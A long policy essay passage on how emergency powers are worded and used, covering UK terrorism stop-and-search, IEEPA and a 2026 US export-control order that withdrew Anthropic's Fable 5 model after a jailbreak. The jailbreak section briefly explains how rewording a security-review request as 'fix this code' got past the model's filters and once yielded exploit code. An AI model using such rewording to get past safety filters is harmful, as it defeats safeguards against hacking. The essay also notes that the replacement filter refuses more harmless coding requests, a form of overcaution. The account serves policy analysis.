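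A power is also easier to use once a government has people whose job is to use it. The officials running NC12's exercises and writing its six-monthly reports would have some interest in showing that the power was needed. But a government can't avoid this problem by leaving its staff untrained, so a drafter who wants the drills has to prevent overuse some other way. *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* (Mason, 2026) describes the War Book, a set of manuals setting out what each British government department should do if war came. Its designers assumed that people who had never seen it could operate it, but Ronald Wells, a Home Office official who worked on it, wrote in his memoirs that they were wrong.

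### Stop and search under the Terrorism Act

A change in British counter-terrorism law was close to an experiment on the wording of a threshold. A strict test replaced a loose one, while the power's subject and the police forces using it stayed the same.

Section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000 let a senior police officer authorise uniformed officers in a chosen area to search people for articles connected with terrorism, without suspecting them of anything. The senior officer needed only to consider the authorisation "expedient" for preventing terrorism. It could last up to 28 days, but lapsed after 48 hours unless the Home Secretary confirmed it.

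In September 2003 police used the power near an arms fair in east London. They held Kevin Gillan, who was cycling to a protest against the fair, for about 20 minutes. They also searched Pennie Quinton, a journalist who had shown them her press cards, and told her to stop filming. Both went to court, and the case revealed that the Metropolitan Police had kept its whole district under back-to-back authorisations since the section came into force in February 2001.

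The House of Lords ruled for the police in 2006. Lord Bingham listed eleven constraints on the power, including the rank of the authorising officer, the time limits, the Home Secretary's confirmation and yearly reports to Parliament. In *Case of Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights decided that these constraints had not proved to be a real curb. An authorisation had only to be "expedient", which meant no more than helpful, so nobody had to assess whether the searches were necessary or proportionate. As far as the court could tell, no Home Secretary had ever refused or shortened an authorisation. The independent reviewer could criticise authorisations but not cancel them.

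The 3,249 days between the section coming into force and the judgment were enough for 116 full-length authorisations in London. If each had carried an independent 5% chance of being refused confirmation, the chance of all 116 being confirmed would have been 0.95^116, or about 0.3%. Either the case for covering all of London stayed strong for nine years, or confirmation was a weak check. Lord Carlile, the independent reviewer, wrote in 2009 that he could see no justification for covering Greater London permanently. He had evidence of officers searching obviously harmless people, apparently to balance the racial statistics, and using the section to help with ordinary policing.

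Early use of the power had looked restrained. Parliament first created it in 1994, in similar terms, after bombings in and around London. Lord Lloyd, a judge who reviewed it in 1996, found that police in London had searched about 10,000 people in roughly six months, and that senior officers had turned down a number of requests. He concluded that the police had used the power with great discretion, and he recommended making it permanent, with the Home Secretary's confirmation as a safeguard. So a few years of restraint under a loose test did not show how officials would use the power later, even with an extra check.

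The table shows the number of searches under section 44 and its successor, section 47A. The figures up to March 2008 are Ministry of Justice statistics that the European Court of Human Rights quoted. Statewatch's *Police powers and procedures 2008/9 report, including stop and search figures* gives the peak figure, and BBC News' *No terror arrests from stop and search, says government* (2010) gives the figure for the following year. The later figures come from the Home Office's *Operation of police powers under the Terrorism Act 2000 and subsequent legislation* (2011) and later Home Office releases.

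| Year to March | Searches | Relevant events |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 33,177 | |
| 2006 | 44,543 | London bombings, July 2005 |
| 2007 | 37,197 | |
| 2008 | 117,278 | Failed car bomb in Haymarket, June 2007 |
| 2009 | 210,013 | |
| 2010 | 101,248 | European judgment, January 2010 |
| 2011 | 9,652 | Ministers restrict searches in July 2010; section 47A replaces section 44 in March 2011 |
| 2012 to 2017 | 0 | |
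| 2018 | 128 | Parsons Green bombing, September 2017 |

The figures up to 2009 cover England and Wales, and the later ones cover Great Britain. Published counts also differ a little. Statewatch's *Under the Terrorism Act 2000 in the year a total of 124,687* gives a higher total for the year to March 2008, and Full Fact (2018) counts 149 searches in the year to March 2018 instead of 128. StopWatch's *Terrorism stop-searches in sharp decline* (2025) found none recorded from then until March 2025, and the Home Office recorded none in 2025. These figures exclude Northern Ireland, where police have used section 47A once, in 2013.

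The searches found very little. BBC News reported that the 101,248 searches in the year to March 2010 led to 506 arrests, none of them related to terrorism. Earlier years produced some terrorism arrests, including 73 in the year to March 2008, but Lord Carlile wrote in 2009 that none of the many thousands of searches had led to a conviction for a terrorism offence. Supporters could reply that searches might deter terrorists without catching any. The Court of Appeal went further in 2004, reasoning that the possible benefit of foiling an attack outweighed the inconvenience to even a large number of people. Because an attack could do so much harm, that reasoning would justify almost any number of searches.

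### How much the new wording did

Section 47A is much stricter. According to the Home Office's *Factsheet disruptive investigatory powers transparency data* (2018), the senior officer must reasonably suspect that an act of terrorism will take place. The officer must also consider the authorisation necessary to prevent the act, and it must cover no larger an area and last no longer than necessary. StopWatch says an authorisation can last at most 14 days.

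Most of the fall from 210,013 searches to zero came before the new section existed, so a critic of loosely worded AI bills could not credit the whole fall to the new wording. In England and Wales, searches fell by 56% in the year to March 2010, while section 44 was still in force. Then, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *Stop and search powers under review as European Court reject UK appeal* (2010) reported, the European Court refused to let the UK take the case to its Grand Chamber. Within days, ministers told police to stop searching individuals without reasonable suspicion. According to the Home Office, police made 22,092 searches in the last three months of 2009 and 30 in the same months of 2010, when the old wording was still on the statute book.

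Use had also varied widely under that wording, so a loose threshold permits heavy use but does not cause it. The Home Office's *Operation of police powers under the Terrorism Act 2000* shows that searches rose more than fivefold between the year to March 2007 and the year to March 2009, while terrorism arrests fell from 215 to 191. No Scottish force had authorised searches under the section by the end of 2005, even for that year's G8 summit in Scotland. Lord Carlile took this as a sign that other search powers were adequate for most purposes.

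British police were also cutting back on searches of every kind. They made over 1.5 million in England and Wales in the year to March 2009, according to Full Fact (2017), and 303,845 in the year to March 2017, according to the Home Office's *Police Powers and Procedures, England and Wales, year ending 31 March 2017* (2017). The most revealing comparison is with section 60 of a 1994 Act, which lets a senior officer authorise searches for weapons without suspicion. Police Professional's *Stop search and arrests at record lows* reports that these searches fell by more than 99% over the same eight years, from about 150,000 to 631, although Parliament had not replaced section 60 with a stricter power. Full Fact attributes the later falls to changes in Home Office and police policy from 2012.

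But that policy cannot explain what happened in 2010. In the year to March 2011, section 44 searches fell by 91%, while the Metropolitan Police's searches under section 43, which requires suspicion of the individual, fell by only 6%. Terrorism arrests fell by about a third. The European judgment and the ministers' response to it explain the fall in section 44 searches far better than a general change in policing or in the threat.

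The strict wording probably mattered more later, by keeping use from rising again. Although terrorists attacked Westminster, Manchester and London Bridge in the spring of 2017, no force in Great Britain authorised section 47A searches until the Parsons Green bombing that September. Four forces then did so, and officers made four arrests from 128 searches. Section 60 searches rose from 631 to 2,501 that year. But the new law changed the threshold, the permitted area and the time limit together, so this case cannot show which change a drafter most needs to copy.

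### Dedicated and general powers side by side

If dedicating a power to one subject made its use routine, governments would use general emergency laws less often. British history partly fits this. Governments proclaimed an emergency under the broadly worded Emergency Powers Act 1920 only 12 times, between 1921 and 1973, but every time over industrial action. Edward Heath's government made five of those proclamations in less than four years. The 1920 Act's successor, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, was still unused in April 2026, according to Mason.

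The United States shows how a general law can become routine. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can declare an emergency without a vote in Congress and gain access to powers in many other statutes. The most used is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the president block transactions and freeze property. To use it, the president must find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. By January 2024 presidents had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA, and 39 were still in force, including the first, over the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

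IEEPA's threshold sounds as demanding as anything in the AI bills. An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress is supposed to consider ending each emergency every six months, but it ignored that duty for decades. It can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, as President Trump did twice in 2019 over the emergency at the Mexican border. In 2025 Trump relied on IEEPA to impose tariffs on most imports. In February 2026, about a year after the first orders, the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not allow these tariffs.

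Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 is also general, and governments have used it once. It applies only if no other Canadian law can deal with the situation effectively. Both houses of Parliament must consider a declaration, and the government must hold an inquiry afterwards. A declaration of a public order emergency expires after 30 days unless Parliament agrees to extend it. Justin Trudeau's government declared an emergency on 14 February 2022, after truck drivers protesting against Covid-19 rules blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. The emergency measures included freezing protesters' bank accounts. The government ended the emergency after nine days.

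The inquiry, led by the judge Paul Rouleau, concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the Act's very high threshold, though he reached that view reluctantly and thought that reasonable people could disagree. The Federal Court disagreed, ruling in January 2024 that the declaration was unreasonable and that some of the measures violated constitutional rights. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld that ruling two years later. These reviews came too late to help the protesters, but a future prime minister would have to expect the same scrutiny.

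A dedicated power can stay unused too. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the orderly liquidation authority, which lets the government take over a failing financial company whose collapse would threaten the financial system. Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and, in most cases, two-thirds of the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) must recommend a takeover. The Treasury Secretary must then agree, after consulting the president. If the company objects, a federal court has 24 hours to rule on whether the decision was arbitrary, and the takeover goes ahead if the court misses the deadline. No Treasury Secretary had used the authority by the end of 2025.

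| Law | Scope | Who can prolong its use | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Powers Act 1920 (UK) | Threats to essential supplies | Government, with Parliament's approval | 12 emergencies |
| Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 (UK) | General | Government, with Parliament's approval | None by April 2026 |
| National Emergencies Act with IEEPA (US) | Foreign threats of almost any kind | The president | 69 emergencies by January 2024 |
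| Emergencies Act (Canada) | General | Government, with Parliament's approval | One emergency |
| Section 44 (UK) | Terrorism | Police, with the Home Secretary's confirmation | Continuous in London for about nine years |
| Section 47A (UK) | Terrorism | Police, with the Home Secretary's confirmation | One episode in Great Britain, one in Northern Ireland |
| Orderly liquidation authority (US) | Failing financial firms | The FDIC, for limited periods beyond three years | None by the end of 2025 |

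### What makes governments declare emergencies

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have studied these questions across many more countries. In *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (2018), they tested whether the rules in a country's constitution help to explain how often its government declares an emergency. They looked at declarations between 1985 and 2014, when at least 137 countries had at least one. To compare the rules, they had built an index of emergency powers from six features of each constitution, which they presented in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018).

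They found that governments declared more emergencies over natural disasters where the constitution made this easier. The same was not true of emergencies over political turmoil, which were more likely during an economic crisis. Constitutional rules therefore seem to affect how often governments declare emergencies, but less so when a government feels threatened. An AI incident could resemble a natural disaster, if a model damaged the electricity grid by accident, or political turmoil, if a model helped the government's opponents to organise.

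They also found that countries with no emergency provisions in their constitutions declared emergencies more often, on average, than countries that had them, which helps the case for dedicated laws. But this only compares averages, and the two groups of countries may differ in many other ways.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, studied terrorism and states of emergency in 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. More attacks made a declaration more likely, and an election year made one less likely. Bjørnskov and Voigt suppose that governments expect emergencies to be unpopular with voters, which fits the idea that fear of losing support limits how often governments declare them. Government repression generally rose substantially after a declaration. Countries already under an emergency were also more likely to suffer further attacks. This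 casts doubt on whether the emergencies worked, although a government may declare one because it expects more attacks.

Ease of use affects what governments do with their powers as well as how often they take them. In a study of natural disasters, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that basic human rights suffer more when an emergency is easier to declare. They also found, to their surprise, that disasters killed more people where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They think the most plausible explanation for the extra deaths is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

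Stricter rules can also lead to lawbreaking. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115 (13%) as unlawful. Autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones. Declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them, perhaps because an impatient government is more likely to skip a step when more are required.

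All of this evidence is observational. A country with a history of coups may write a strict constitution because of the coups, and still have more emergencies than a peaceful country with a loose one. The studies also concern national emergencies under constitutions, which are far more visible than an order to one company under an ordinary statute. If visibility restrains governments, the results may understate how often a minister would use a narrow, less visible power.

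### The subject of a law or its rules

The cases give little evidence that a power becomes routine because it is dedicated. Section 44 and the orderly liquidation authority each covered a single subject, but police used Section 44 every day and nobody has used the liquidation authority. Use of the general laws varies just as much, with dozens of American emergencies in force and none under Part 2 of the British Act.

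Strict wording alone does not explain the difference either, since IEEPA is strictly worded and heavily used. Renewal rules explain it better. In the two heavily used cases, section 44 and IEEPA, the executive could extend a measure alone, while under the British and Canadian general laws it needed parliament's agreement. There are two exceptions. The FDIC can extend a takeover under the liquidation authority by itself, but several separate bodies must agree before one starts. The Home Secretary still confirms authorisations under section 47A, but the stricter test and the memory of losing in court seem to have been enough to limit its use. Legislatures are not always strict, and MPs approved the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act at every six-monthly review.

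Seven laws cannot settle whether an AI emergency power would become routine, particularly because the need for them differed so much. London faced a continuing terrorist threat, and American presidents impose sanctions as a normal part of foreign policy, while large financial companies seldom collapse. The number of AI incidents that meet a law's trigger could matter more than any renewal rule. The AI Kill Switch Act has the highest risk of routine use, because a large company's models might meet its concealment test every day.

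The same bill's orders have no end date, so they would not even need the renewal that London's police had to seek every 28 days. Total shutdowns would probably stay rare because they would anger millions of customers, but small orders, such as suspending an account, could well become routine within a few years.

NC12 has the same fault on duration, but closing a data centre is expensive and hard to hide, and the minister must report to Parliament within seven days. The section 44 authorisations, by contrast, were secret, and only a lawsuit revealed that they had covered London continuously. NC12 therefore seems more likely to produce one order that lasts too long than to produce many orders. Anthropic's draft is closest to the liquidation authority, since a court must agree first, and its likelier problem is that officials would never use it.

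### When nobody uses the power

Defenders of lower thresholds can reply that a power may go unused because it is unusable. Their best example is Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act, which was not used even during the Covid-19 pandemic. The legal scholar Clive Walker, whose argument Mason summarises, thinks the severity of the powers is only part of the reason. In his view, politicians also dislike admitting that a crisis may be beyond their control and are reluctant to submit to the Act's votes in Parliament and review by the courts. The safeguards that keep Part 2 from becoming routine may therefore also deter ministers from using it when they should.

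Ministers who avoid a strict law may use another one instead. In 2020 they locked down England under public health legislation, which let them make the regulations first and seek Parliament's approval up to 28 days later. Similarly, when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, American regulators used ordinary banking law instead of the liquidation authority. An exception in that law for risks to the whole financial system let them protect every depositor. This was sensible, because the older law was made for banks and its exception needed the agreement of much the same bodies as the liquidation authority did.

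Whether such a shift does harm depends on which law officials turn to. After the attacks of 2017, the Metropolitan Police increased its section 43 searches by 70%, to 768, according to Police Professional. Those searches require suspicion of the individual, so officers had moved to a power that protects the public better. In an earlier shift, officers moved to a power that protects the public less. Statewatch's *Anti-terrorist stop & searches double official figures*, a study of statistics published in December 2003, found that many forces were recording anti-terrorist searches under section 60. Counting them raised the total from 32,100 to 71,100. Section 60 searches did not need the Home Secretary's confirmation and did not appear in the terrorism figures.

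Terrorism law also shows that officials can use one power heavily while rarely using another that has strict conditions. In 2025, a year with no section 47A searches, police in Great Britain made 3,034 terrorism-related arrests, according to the Home Office. Of these, 2,779 were on suspicion of supporting Palestine Action, a protest group that the government had banned that July. Counting only the searches would therefore greatly understate how much the police used their terrorism powers.

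An AI shutdown power could likewise stay unused while officials controlled AI companies by other means, as the Commerce Department did with its export-control letters in June 2026. Drafters can at least make this visible by requiring ministers to report every emergency order against an AI system, whichever statute they use.

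## Applying the same checks to the powers governments already use

The US government used the Commerce Department's export-control letters of June 2026 to take two leading AI models out of service without any AI law. That makes the letters the best available test of the defenders' reply. If the defenders are right, export control should do badly on the same three checks: how well its definitions fit AI, whether it suits the crisis, and how high a bar it sets for use.

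### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. It offered Fable 5 to everyone, with automatic filters that block requests for help with hacking.

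Researchers at Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, found a way around Fable 5's filters. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the Treasury Secretary, and that a 24-hour scramble followed. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The company immediately needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

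On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That phrase gives other developers little idea of what they would have to do to get a similar order lifted.

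### How an "is informed" letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Normally BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check whether their product is on it.

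In an "is informed" letter, BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new rule would usually need. The department can block a transaction without banning it, by requiring a licence and then not granting one. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

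Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

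The order also reached people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, letting a Canadian engineer read controlled source code in San Francisco counts as an export to Canada.

Such an order is difficult to challenge because the 2018 Act exempts the department's decisions from the usual federal statute on judicial review. A company's main options are to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

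### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, whom Rozenshtein (2026) quotes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks described the flaw as a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) that could make a cyber weapon operable. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they turned to export control as a last resort when the company refused.

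Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic also disputes that it refused to help. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the company complained of a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details and no genuine request to cooperate.

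According to CEPA, the researchers took open-source code with known security flaws, added new code with flaws they had planted, and asked the models to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but asking the models to "fix this code" got past the filters. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to assess the research, concluded that the export controls harmed American cybersecurity. Defenders ask models to find and repair flaws every day. But Anthropic acknowledges that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This is the most worrying result, and CEPA's description leaves it out.

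Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites New York Times reporting that some of the officials involved also came to think the document behind the alarm was misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities.

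If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented almost no harm. Officials had a better argument on the first evening. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so a trick that got a harmless task past the filters might, with some changes, have worked for a dangerous one, and only testing could rule that out. But Anthropic had already made a comparison with GPT-5.5 when it published its statement that day, so an independent laboratory could probably have checked the main claims within days. The uncertainty justifies a short pause much better than one of 18 days.

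### Whether using a model is an export

A compute threshold becomes outdated when engineers learn to do more with less of it. Export control has a different problem, because its concepts were developed for exporters who send something abroad. When someone in Paris uses a model hosted in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only the questions and answers travel. Tech Policy Press describes this as access to the capability crossing the border without possession of the technology.

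The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the legal difficulty of treating access to Fable as an export. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to it. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

Commerce could reply that users can distil a model's abilities into a model of their own. But the regulations already exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code with much effort. If that possibility does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

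The department's earlier position also counts against it. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that legislators did not think BIS clearly had this power already, even if they passed it only to remove doubt.

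Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible, but how plausible depends on what exactly the department was controlling.

| What the control covers | How well export law fits | Whom it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Well, because they are the technology itself | Foreign employees with access to them, but not ordinary users |
| Dangerous answers, such as code for an attack | Arguably, if the answer is information needed to develop or use a controlled item | Foreign users who get past the filters |
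| Any use of the running model | Badly, given the department's own earlier opinions | Every foreign user |

Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves and did not identify which controlled items they would help anyone develop or use. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces the word back to at least 1996, long before there were language models to export.

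Export control therefore does worse than the AI bills on definition, since Fable 5 would clearly count as an AI system under NC12. An outdated threshold in a dedicated law can leave a minister without power over a dangerous model, whereas an outdated word in export law let the Commerce Secretary act and left other people to contest it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, had been without Fable 5 for 11 days when it sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the order.

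### A nationality rule for a flaw in the filters

The government described the crisis as a weakness in a model's safeguards, but its order restricted access by nationality. An American criminal could lawfully have kept using the jailbreak, while a French or British engineer protecting a power station lost access. R Street, a Washington think tank, pointed out that an American could also have passed the model's answers to a foreigner.

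Christakis thinks the nationality rule resulted from the legal power officials used, since they seem to have wanted the models withdrawn for everyone. He looked for a law that would have let them order this directly and found none that clearly fitted. IEEPA, the sanctions law, covers only threats that come largely from abroad, and its exemption for informational materials might protect a service that produces text. The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government make companies produce things, not withdraw them.

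The shutdown inside the United States was therefore a side effect. If Anthropic had been able to identify its foreign users, it could have complied while continuing to serve Americans. It may be able to identify them next time because, as the law firm HSF Kramer noticed, it changed its privacy policy during the episode to allow it to collect data on citizenship. A government that relies on export control to shut down a model in an emergency may then find that the model stays available at home.

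The order also hurt some of the people it was supposed to protect. Allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A week before the order, a presidential memorandum said that no company should be able to cut American forces off from an AI system they depended on. The government then made Anthropic cut off America's allies in much the same way.

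Anthropic eventually dealt with the jailbreak by training a new filter while working with the government. By the company's figures, the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refuses more harmless coding requests. A law written for AI could have let an official order that fix and leave the model running with extra monitoring in the meantime. The department had no direct way to do this under export law, so it got the fix by negotiating while the models were switched off.

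### A bar that nobody published

The term "unacceptable risk" sets no minimum for how severe, likely or imminent the harm must be. The regulation limits the risk to military intelligence uses and users in particular countries, but Lutnick applied the licence requirement to foreigners from every country. The government published no standard, evidence or order, and the letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained it on 16 June. Until then, even specialists had to guess which power Lutnick had used. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* discussed the department's authority over weapons of mass destruction, which was not one of the two grounds.

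The government was also developing its own standard. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary reviews of new models and told officials to develop benchmarks for deciding which models the reviews should cover. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) judges that the benchmarks were almost certainly unfinished ten days later. Anthropic had let American and British government testers examine Fable 5's safeguards before release, but this voluntary cooperation did not protect the company from a compulsory order.

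Models with apparently similar abilities stayed on sale, and Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to impose the same controls on them. This made some people suspect a grudge, particularly because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was already in a dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. But later in June the government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organisations first, and OpenAI did so. The government does not have to meet any legal standard to make an informal request like this.

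Rozenshtein concludes that Congress must set a standard and a process if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off. Just Security argues that unless the government is willing to consider wider safety regulation, the department may have only private, one-off directives to use.

Rasser's proposal is the most detailed. He wants a statutory agency to check a serious claim within 72 hours, after which the government could impose a temporary restriction in proportion to the danger. The restriction would lapse unless a written decision followed within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak might require just a repair and monitoring, and only an acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order.

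This process could permit a shutdown of up to 33 days (72 hours plus 30 days), longer than the one in June. Its advantage is that an independent party would test the claim in the first three days. If Anthropic's results were correct, the test would have shown that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, and the agency could have chosen a milder response.

### The case for the order

The best defence of the order is that officials had to decide before they could be sure. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out this argument in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export law has always covered intangible technology, so if officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. On that reading, the system worked as its designers intended.

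Other observers support parts of this defence. Mayer Brown, though doubtful about the law, accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. Forecast International expected a challenge by Anthropic to struggle, partly because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned so strongly about the dangers of advanced AI that even excessive official concern might look reasonable. Christakis adds that European authorities would also have felt pressure to act given the same warning.

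Supporters of dedicated AI laws cannot easily object to stopping first and arguing later, because NC12 and the AI Kill Switch Act both rely on it. Their objection has to be that no deadline or independent test then forced the department to justify keeping the models off. Sacks's own defence supports their case, because if export control really was the last resort, the government had no better tool for an AI product it believed to be dangerous.

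### How far the American case applies

Critics of dedicated laws can answer that export control is not civil-emergency law. Lutnick needed no legislative vote and faced no 30-day limit, whereas a British minister using Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act would have faced both. The June order therefore gives almost no reason to think Part 2 would work badly for AI. This is a good answer about Part 2, but British ministers also have general-purpose powers. Britain's export rules likewise let officials inform a company that it needs a licence, and the cyber bill would let a minister direct in secret that a supplier's product be removed. The fairest British comparison for NC12 includes these powers as well as Part 2.

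The second answer is that one episode is weak evidence, especially one that ended in 18 days and involved an administration already feuding with the company. A different Commerce Secretary might have used the same statute more carefully, and a dedicated law would not have made this one careful. But the quick ending only partly supports the critics. Neither the letter nor the statute required the department to stop after 18 days. It stopped because both sides wanted a settlement, and a smaller company, or one without a new filter to offer, might have waited much longer.

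These answers weaken the conclusion that general-purpose powers usually do worse than a dedicated law. They do not affect the more limited conclusion that the US government can already shut down a leading model worldwide without meeting any published standard, because a single example is enough to support it.

### Why a new law adds to the old ones

The critics' most important answer holds even if the defenders are right that export control is vague, badly suited to AI and too easy to use. Passing an AI law does not remove that older power, so the government would have both.

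Suppose, for illustration, that export control lets an official act once the chance of serious harm reaches 5%, and that Congress passes an AI law with a bar of 15%. An official who thinks the chance is 8% can still use export control. With several powers available, the bar that matters is the lowest:

effective bar = min(b₁, b₂, …, bₙ),

where each b is the bar for one power. A new law can lower that minimum or leave it where it was, but it cannot raise it. A carefully drafted AI law with a high threshold, independent tests and a short time limit might therefore have made no difference to an official determined to send the June letter.

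Another dispute between Anthropic and the government shows how useful a second statute can be. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a national security "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth made two designations, one under section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code and the other under section 3252 of title 10, according to the company's appeal brief (Anthropic 2026).

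The courts reached opposite results in the two cases. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down the title 10 designation, finding that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the title 41 designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic therefore remained excluded from military contracts.

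On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so. The problem of definition also recurs in this dispute. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling, although Congress had written the law with different threats in mind.

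Defenders can reply that officials would often prefer a clear new power to a doubtful old one, because the new power is safer in court. That is probably true of careful officials. But the new law's conditions are meant for officials who want to avoid them, and those officials have an incentive to use the old power instead.

Defenders might also hope that courts would treat the new law as a limit on the old ones. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote in an influential opinion that a president's power is weakest when used against the will of Congress. But Truman had no statute authorising the seizure, whereas the Commerce Department would be relying on one. American courts are also reluctant to decide that a new statute has implicitly repealed an older one.

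In Britain the problem is smaller for Part 2, which already requires ministers to explain why they are not relying on an existing power. The export rules and the cyber bill's directions would remain available alongside a new shutdown power.

### What an exclusivity clause can do

A legislature can prevent this by adding an exclusivity clause, which makes one statute the only lawful route to a given kind of order. The clause would raise the bar in the earlier example from 5% to 15%.

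The best-known American example is in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). Congress passed it after investigators found that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans for decades without warrants. FISA set up a court to approve electronic surveillance for intelligence purposes inside the United States. Congress also declared that FISA and the ordinary wiretapping laws were the "exclusive means" for such surveillance, and made it a crime for officials to conduct it without legal authority.

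The clause did not stop President George W. Bush from authorising the National Security Agency in October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without the court's approval. The public learned of this in December 2005. The Justice Department argued that Congress had permitted the surveillance by authorising military force against al-Qaeda, and that FISA would be unconstitutional if it prevented the president from ordering the surveillance. The government put the programme under the court's supervision in January 2007, more than five years after it began.

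Two federal judges ruled against the government, but appeals courts overturned both rulings. In one case the plaintiffs could not show that the agency had listened to them, and in the other the government was immune from the claim for damages. In 2008 Congress closed the loophole that the Justice Department had used, so that a later statute creates an exception only if it expressly authorises electronic surveillance. Since then, the best-known breaches have been of the system's internal rules. For example, a court opinion released in 2023 recorded more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of data collected under the Act.

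An exclusivity clause might work better for AI shutdowns than for secret surveillance, because shutdowns are hard to hide from the people they affect. Surveillance targets seldom know that they have a case, but Anthropic knew about its order within minutes and its customers knew by the next morning. A company might still prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did, so the clause should let affected customers sue too. It would also have to cover any order that has the effect of a shutdown. If it covered only "shutdown orders", the Commerce Department could reply that it had merely required a licence.

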